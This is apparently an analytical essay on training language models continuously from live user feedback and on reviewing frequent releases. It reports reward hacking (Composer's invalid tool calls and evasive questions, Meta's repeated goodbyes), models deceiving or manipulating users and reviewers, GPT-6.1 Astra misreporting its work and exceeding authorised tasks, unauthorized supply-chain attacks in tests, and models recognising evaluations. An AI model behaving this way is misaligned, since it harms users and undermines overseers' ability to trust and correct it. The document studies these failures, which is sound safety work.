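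Under this law, each further nat of useful divergence needs about e, or 2.7, times as many comparisons in total. Take a product that collects 10,000 comparisons a day, and suppose again that 1% of all possible responses are relevant to a given prompt. The data ceiling from the earlier section then gives these figures, with σ as the standard deviation of gold reward under the original model:

| Days of collection | Comparisons | Useful KL divergence | Ceiling on the gain |
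|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 82 | 820,000 | 9.7 nats | 4.4σ |
| 222 | 2.2 million | 10.7 nats | 4.6σ |
| 603 | 6.0 million | 11.7 nats | 4.8σ |
| 1,638 | 16.4 million | 12.7 nats | 5.0σ |

The ceiling is 8.7 nats after the first month and rises by only four more over the next four and a half years. It keeps rising indefinitely, but reaching twice its one-month level would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

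This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds. If every round uses the same number of comparisons, the best gold reward in their formula grows in proportion to the total number, the pattern that fitted Aouad and colleagues' data worst. But Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses every pair before seeing any labels, whereas in iterated RLHF, labellers judge responses from a policy that has already improved. Extending Aouad and colleagues' law to a live system is therefore an inference.

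The inference seems safe within the paper's mathematical model, where each response has an independent gold reward, so the labels collected so far don't help predict which untested responses will be good. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, however they are chosen, and the best relevant response among them limits the gain. But the rewards of actual responses aren't independent. If people like one clear explanation, they will probably like similar ones, and a policy that has learned this can generate better candidates than the original model would. Adaptive collection could therefore beat the law to the extent that preferences generalize.

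### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Theory gives some support for adaptive collection. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the efficiency of offline RLHF is limited by how well its dataset covers good responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an online algorithm that collects one new comparison from the current policy in each round, then updates the policy using all the comparisons so far. Under what the book calls mild assumptions, the algorithm's cumulative regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth. This result concerns how efficiently the algorithm approaches a best policy, so it doesn't imply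 unlimited improvement.

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on human choices simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper compared four schedules. The offline version collected every comparison from the original policy before training anything else. The periodic version retrained its reward model and policy from their starting points after every 25,600 choices. The online version adjusted both after each batch of 64 prompts. The fourth version also estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used that estimate to choose which responses to compare.

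With fewer than 20,000 choices, the fourth version matched the offline version's performance on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage will grow, so that a million choices would match a billion offline. From the first comparison to the second, the online data grow 50-fold and the equivalent offline data 5,000-fold. By Aouad and colleagues' law, a 5,000-fold increase in offline data supports about 8.5 more nats, whereas a 50-fold increase supports 3.9. Adaptive collection would then roughly double the nats gained from each multiplication of the dataset, but growth could still be logarithmic, with each further nat needing a fixed multiple of the data. This estimate is rough because it applies one group's law to another's projection.

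Frequent updates to the reward model didn't guarantee stable training. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped prevent this but reduced performance. Their solution adds a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal for each response. That signal was previously the predicted probability that the response would beat its rival, minus one half. The fact that such a small change to the update rule helped suggests that the collapse may have been an instability in the algorithm rather than overoptimization, but they don't establish the cause.

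Their policy is also held near a moving average of its own recent weights instead of a fixed reference, so the limit on its distance from the original model weakens as training continues, much as it does with reference resets. The training set had 200,000 prompts, or 3,125 batches, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would behave over years of updates. The same simulator supplied the choices and determined the final win rates, so the experiment also can't reveal whether the policy has learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

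### Updating the reward model without new labels

Human judgements are expensive, so some researchers try to keep the reward model current without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model reads the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy produces as it processes a response. At each step, the reward model scores a group of responses to the same prompt. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and trains on that pair. A second training term widens the differences between scores within a group. R2M updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the added computation small.

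With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and RLOO, a simple relative of PPO, R2M raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. With a smaller policy, it raised the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 26.4%, below that of ordinary training. A variant that updated only the scoring layer, using the old reward model's rankings, reached 31.8% on AlpacaEval but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%.

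These results suggest that a reward model can make better use of what it has already learned about human preferences. But R2M adds no new judgements, and the best case for open-ended training depends on them. If the reward model ranks an exploit first, R2M labels it as the preferred response and trains the reward model to favour it more strongly. Huang, Xia and colleagues also found that policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference model. This helped in their fairly short runs, where the rankings were apparently good enough, but in a longer run it would give the policy more room to exploit any wrong rankings.

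## Learning from live users and real outcomes

Retraining can improve a reward model only as fast as new human judgements arrive. A product with many users collects reactions all day at no extra cost, and developers can use these directly as the reward. This avoids a reward model's errors in predicting how people would react to an unusual response, because the live system shows the response to a user and records what happens. The reaction is still a proxy for quality, since people sometimes keep bad code.

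### Tab and the accept button

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

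$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To improve the policy, Cursor estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;R(s,a)\big]$$

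Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion and R is the reward. For each suggestion, the training program calculates the change to the weights that would make it more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. The average of these products is correct only if the suggestions came from the policy now in training. Each update changes the policy slightly, so Cursor has to release the new one to get data for the next step. In September 2025, releasing a policy and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

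In a bounded run, developers take many training steps for each release, but here each step needs its own release. Waiting for users slows training. At Tab's pace, InstructGPT's 500 rounds would have taken 31 to 42 days. The slower pace gives people more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit a run that continues for years.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones they would have rejected, as Cursor intended.

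Acceptance rate can still be a misleading target. GitHub originally optimized Copilot, a competing product, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary commentary.

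### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's task is harder than Tab's because it involves reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns this data into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and releases the new checkpoint if automated tests find no significant regressions.

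A cycle takes only about five hours, so all or nearly all of the data comes from the policy being trained. The reward is still noisy enough that Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

They report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which compare versions of the model on live users:

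| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or test lengths. The first two measures also resemble the reward. Jackson and colleagues say part of the reward came from the model's edits, but they don't list the reward's components. If the reward included these measures, the gains show mainly that the proxy reward rose, which also happens during overoptimization.

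### Two hacks in production

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, instructions that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the zero from an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Tab had learned to stay silent for the same reason, which Cursor had intended. Cursor fixed Composer's problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how anyone noticed the problem.

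The other hack also let Composer avoid a bad score. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk, but they say the editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

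In both cases the policy could influence whether Cursor scored its work on a hard task. A developer can check for this by working out what reward the model gets for each way of not attempting a task, including ways that remove the example from the data.

### Whether users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects data and computes rewards. But they argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no evidence outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

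Cursor's later *Introducing Composer 2.5* offers some support for this. It describes artificial tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to write it again and pass the original tests. In one task, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and decoded it to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and output. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. These tricks worked because the answer had once existed and traces of it remained. When a user requests a new feature, the codebase contains no such traces, so live requests rule out many exploits that depend on how people construct test problems.

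However, monitoring simulated training can also reveal bugs. Cursor found these hacks without any users, by running AI monitoring tools over the training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company also monitored simulated training for the previous version. It saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and it added new rewards during the run.

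Composer's two production hacks also support the argument less than they seem to. If the reward had reflected users' annoyance, training would have corrected both behaviours on its own, but the reward favoured them until staff changed it. Monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users.

Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. If it does, raising the reward improves the model by definition, whether in a simulation or a live product. Live use is more likely to reveal that the assumption is false, but only through faults that users can see. A programmer will notice a command that fails, but may keep working code that stores passwords insecurely. Cursor would then count the edit as one that stayed in the codebase.

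Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the edit might not cause a failure until 30 days later. At one release every five hours, Cursor would have released 144 more checkpoints by then. It could wait for the outcome and give up its fast cycle, or train on the behaviour of a much older policy, which Jackson and colleagues want to avoid. They expect longer delays as agents work in the background for hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge finished work instead of a single edit.

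### Meta's heart reactions

Users may also reward a hack they can plainly see. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models for Meta's chatbot to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million logged examples to predict the chance of a Love reaction. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy for about 10,000 steps with a KL penalty to the starting model. The run was bounded and used past reactions rather than live feedback, but they then tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

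| | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no Love reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in Love reactions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%.

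People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy trained with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions of Meta's model also asked too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the baseline. Composer's reward had the opposite effect and led Composer to ask too many questions.

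The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot, but we can't tell from the number of hearts whether this was a real benefit or a broader, less obvious form of reward hacking.

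Real users gave the most hearts to the version with the worst hacking, so the live test didn't expose the problem. The researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading responses. Their reward model had looked very reliable earlier, when its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from live users across ten model versions not directly optimized for hearts. But that correlation couldn't show how the score would behave once a policy was trained on it.

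Users might eventually have tired of the goodbyes and stopped rewarding them. Continued training on fresh reactions could then have corrected the behaviour, in line with Cursor's argument, but a bounded run can't test this. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in their second week, though this doesn't show that increasing hearts would increase retention. They also warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. For future work, they suggest optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high enough.

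### When the model can influence the reaction

A policy can also get better feedback by misleading users, or by identifying those who reward bad advice and giving it to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users because testing on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult.

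The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model. In each round, the current policy held new conversations, and another language model rated its messages from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They then updated the policy with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of responses. The new policy produced the data for the next round, much as in a live system.

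In one setting, a booking assistant's tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the policy learned to claim that bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of their plans. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drinking, gambling or theft when users wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

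Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users *gameable*, meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. Descriptions of the users' characters contained hints about which ones were gameable. The policy learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the policy learned to identify them by their favourite colour, which was the only clue. When the two groups started with identical messages, the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

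This seriously weakens the claim that hacks become bug reports, because the users the policy harms give it good ratings. An A/B test would show a slight improvement in average satisfaction. The change would also be hard to see in the average KL divergence, because a shift of ten nats with 2% of users adds only 0.2 nats to the average.

The experiment also shows how early stopping and checkpoint selection can fail together. Williams and colleagues trained until the simulated users' ratings levelled off, then examined the checkpoint with the highest rating, as they thought a developer would. The policy had learned to exploit those ratings, so neither the stopping rule nor the choice of checkpoint offered any protection.

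Other safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original model.

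These results show that such behaviour can develop, but they don't measure how often it would in practice. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but not in anything close to a frontier model. A coding assistant probably has fewer opportunities to manipulate users than a therapy chatbot, because the code has to run. But it could reduce the number of dissatisfied messages by confidently describing unfinished work as complete, much as the booking assistant did. Cursor hasn't reported that Composer did this.

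### Limits in live systems

Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues mention a step limit, a KL penalty or a reference reset in live training, though Cursor may use some of these without having described them. Cursor did use KL regularization in Composer 2's simulated training, and chose its KL estimator with large divergences in mind.

Let r be a response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The standard estimate averages −ln r over the policy's own responses. Many open-source programs use

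$$(r-1)-\ln r$$

instead, which has the same average and varies less from sample to sample while the policies are close. But suppose the reference gives a response half the time and the policy now gives it once in 10,000. On the rare occasions when it appears, r is 5,000 and dominates the estimate. Cursor uses −ln r for this reason. In a long live run, a developer who relied on the more popular estimator would get the least reliable measurements when the policy had moved furthest.

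New model versions have also interrupted Cursor's live training, whether or not the company intended this as a safeguard. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than from the Composer 1.5 weights that live users had helped to train. It could still keep its data and corrected reward functions. Composer 2.5, which came out on 18 May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Starting again from a base model resembles the restarts from an original model that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments on iterated RLHF. It also means that Cursor's reports don't show what happens when one set of weights learns from users for years.

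Few other developers have described comparable systems. GitHub's account of the model that suggests a programmer's next edit describes reinforcement learning against an automated grader, not live reactions. GitHub designed the grader to judge the quality of each edit, partly so that it could train the model on code without human labels. RLinf, an open-source training framework, offers a version of Cursor's method. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes using each accept or reject as the reward and sending the updated model back to users for more feedback. After training, the model goes into production if its acceptance rate in an A/B test is higher than the original's. The test measures the same reaction that training optimized, so a model that had learned to win acceptance with worse suggestions would pass.

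## Choosing and reviewing checkpoints in a stream of releases

Developers can refuse to release a new checkpoint. This protects users even if the reward is faulty and the policy has moved too far, as long as the developers can recognise a bad model. In an open-ended run, they have to make this decision with every update, rather than once as in a bounded run.

### How OpenAI reviews a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Researchers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. Automatic tests scored its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", OpenAI's term for spending a long time talking to the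 model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model before deciding whether to release the candidate.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it had few candidates and plenty of time to study each. The procedure also depends on tests that training hasn't influenced and on reviewers who can tell a good model from a bad one.

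Even at this pace, the review failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its model *sycophantic*, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

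The automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

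The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had also used, so a good result was weak evidence of quality. A few people's vague impressions were better evidence. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It had already promised, in an earlier statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term feedback should be more reliable, but it takes longer to collect.

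In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

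The model had improved in another respect, because it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. A score that rewarded only finished tasks might therefore have favoured the new model.

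OpenAI had good conditions for this review, with one candidate, a planned release date and an earlier model for comparison. The faults were also fairly easy to test for, since an evaluator can compare a model's account of its work with a log of its actions. Excessive flattery is harder to test for because it leaves no comparable record.

### 1,752 releases a year

At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a product has 1,752 releases a year. Suppose each release has an independent 0.1% chance of carrying a serious fault past the tests. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

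$$1-(1-0.001)^{1752}\approx 83\%$$

The same calculation gives these results for slower schedules:

| Release schedule | Releases a year | Chance of at least one serious fault | Highest risk per release that keeps the yearly chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 83% | 1 in 34,000 |
| Daily | 365 | 31% | 1 in 7,100 |
| Weekly | 52 | 5.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monthly | 12 | 1.2% | 1 in 234 |

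The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the table probably exaggerates the difference between schedules. A checkpoint trained on five hours of feedback changes less than one trained on a month of it, so releasing it should carry less risk. Consecutive checkpoints are also nearly identical, so their faults aren't independent. If the risk depended only on the total amount of training, new faults would arise equally often on every schedule.

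But a monthly release would still allow about 730 hours of review to find those faults, while a five-hour cycle would allow less than five, because collecting data and training take up part of it. Few steps in OpenAI's procedure other than the automatic tests would fit into that time.

### When the tests select the model

Developers often choose checkpoints by score, so the choice itself optimizes the score. *PragReST* (2026), which trained models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every reinforcement learning step and reported results for the one with the highest score on held-out examples. This rule prevented hand-picking. However, the score was the training reward, calculated with the same judge model, so a policy that had learned to fool the judge would probably score well on the held-out examples too.

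Random error also makes the checkpoint with the highest score look better than it is. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 runs with between 10 and 31 checkpoints each. The best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. They picked each run's most accurate checkpoint using half of the test questions. It beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

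In mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint using just over 300 separate questions instead of 32 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by only about 0.3 points, and Chang and colleagues still couldn't establish that it was better than the final checkpoint. Their models learned to imitate fixed examples, so they had no reward to hack. Checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that has gone past its peak may differ much more in quality, in which case selection would help more.

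Picking the best checkpoint is like best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of responses. If a developer could choose once from 1,752 independent candidates, the best-of-n formula would give a divergence of about 6.5 nats. A stream of releases applies selection repeatedly. Suppose the tests reject one checkpoint in ten, and the developer then retrains from the last accepted one until a candidate passes. Each acceptance contributes ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, and a year of them contributes about 185 nats. (These figures measure how far the tests change which sequence of models gets released, so they aren't comparable with a policy's divergence from its reference.)

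Much of this selection removes real faults, as the tests are meant to do. But if flattery raises a model's test scores, selection will also favour flattering models. Reusing the tests also makes them less trustworthy, as happens with the held-out signals used for early stopping.

### Declines too small to notice

A new version can be slightly worse than the last one and still pass. If this happens repeatedly, quality can fall a long way without any version failing a test. Statisticians call this *bio-creep* in drug trials, where a new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the current one, and then becomes the standard for the next trial.

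*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed each update separately, but it was considering automatic approvals. In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) or both, and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

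In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table shows the specificity of the final approved version. Sensitivity was almost the same.

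| Each update had to be acceptable compared with | Gradually worse proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version | 78% | 80% |
| No updates allowed | 79% | 70% |

Comparing each update with the last version missed the gradual decline. Comparing it with the original version caught the decline but did worse in the other simulation, because once the software had improved, a bad update could still beat the original. Comparing each update with every approved version worked in both simulations.

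That rule also limited errors by having each test use up part of an error budget, which kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. With an unlimited window, the budget would never recover, and even good updates would have trouble passing. The rule also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing, because bad updates looked good at times. The final specificity in that case was 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, but users of a deployed language model keep changing what they ask.

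Frequent releases make a gradual decline harder to see. Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy and loses 0.01 percentage points with each of 1,752 releases, or 17.5 points in a year. Reliably detecting one of those steps would take roughly 250 million test answers from each version. Detecting the whole year's decline would take only about 100 answers each from the original and latest versions. Jackson and colleagues compare each update to Composer with the previous checkpoint but don't mention a regular comparison with a much older one, which would require little extra testing.

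### More convincing mistakes

Human review can fail because reinforcement learning has made a model's mistakes more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program written by a model, and could write and run their own tests.

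The researchers trained the question-answering model with two alternative reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
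|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On questions, they learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

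The models were small by current standards, and the reviewers worked under time limits. The dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can find these errors, but they wouldn't have enough time in a five-hour cycle. The study used 150 hours of human work, and repeating that for 1,752 releases a year would take about 263,000 hours, or roughly 140 people working full time.

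Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own model can be misled in the same way. OpenAI's testers did sense a problem with GPT-4o, so experienced reviewers may be harder to fool, at least when they can talk to the model at length.

### Models that recognise a test

A review also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models. In every model, a simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

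A model can register this difference without acting on it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence on whether models do. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found in 2025 that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change to open-weight reasoning models in 2026 and found at most small effects on their answers. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

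The same uncertainty affects tests of GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of the model that OpenAI withheld. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorized supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation might have influenced its behaviour. Such awareness could have made the model look worse than it is, if it attacked because nobody would be harmed.

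A stream of releases could worsen the problem of models recognising tests. If checkpoints that recognise tests behave better during them, those checkpoints will be rejected less often, so later training will build on them. This is a prediction from how selection works, and the size of the effect is unclear.

Sometimes an evaluator should decline to give a verdict on a checkpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In a bounded run, the developers can then delay the release and design better tests. An automatic process that only passes or fails each checkpoint can't withhold a verdict unless someone builds in that option.

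### Rollback and staged release

A developer who releases a bad checkpoint can restore an earlier one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and the episode lasted about five days. Rollback is a strong safeguard against sudden faults that people quickly recognise, but it can't undo the effects of bad advice users have already followed.

Rollback is harder in a fast stream of releases. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem. At one release every five hours, it would have released about 14 more checkpoints by then, all trained from the faulty one. Restoring the previous version wouldn't help, so the developer would have to find the last good checkpoint and decide what to do with the feedback collected since. After a gradual decline, there may be no clear last good version.

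A *staged release* limits harm by giving each update to a small group of users first. Busy products have enough traffic for a staged release to reveal quite rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests, a developer needs about 300,000 requests. At the volume that Cursor's Tab model handled in September 2025, 1% of traffic would provide about 830,000 requests in five hours.

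Even in a staged release, someone has to recognise the fault. OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release, and the users in it liked the sycophantic model. Harm that takes a week to appear would need a stage of at least a week, far longer than a five-hour cycle.

### Automated auditing

Automatic tests can run on every checkpoint, so better tests could remove much of the time pressure. Kaplan calibrates such a test like a laboratory instrument. He compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, to learn how much of a measured change is noise. He then fine-tunes models on known amounts of harmful advice to find how large a change must be for the test to detect it. When the test shows no change, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

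The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in how often models sought more resources for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers, so asking more questions helped more than using a better AI judge. A consistent bias in the judge cancels out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change.

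The main experiment also showed that a developer who tests a model only in its default setting can miss harmful changes from training. Kaplan trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, as it does by default, training on data that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect on its answers compared with training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

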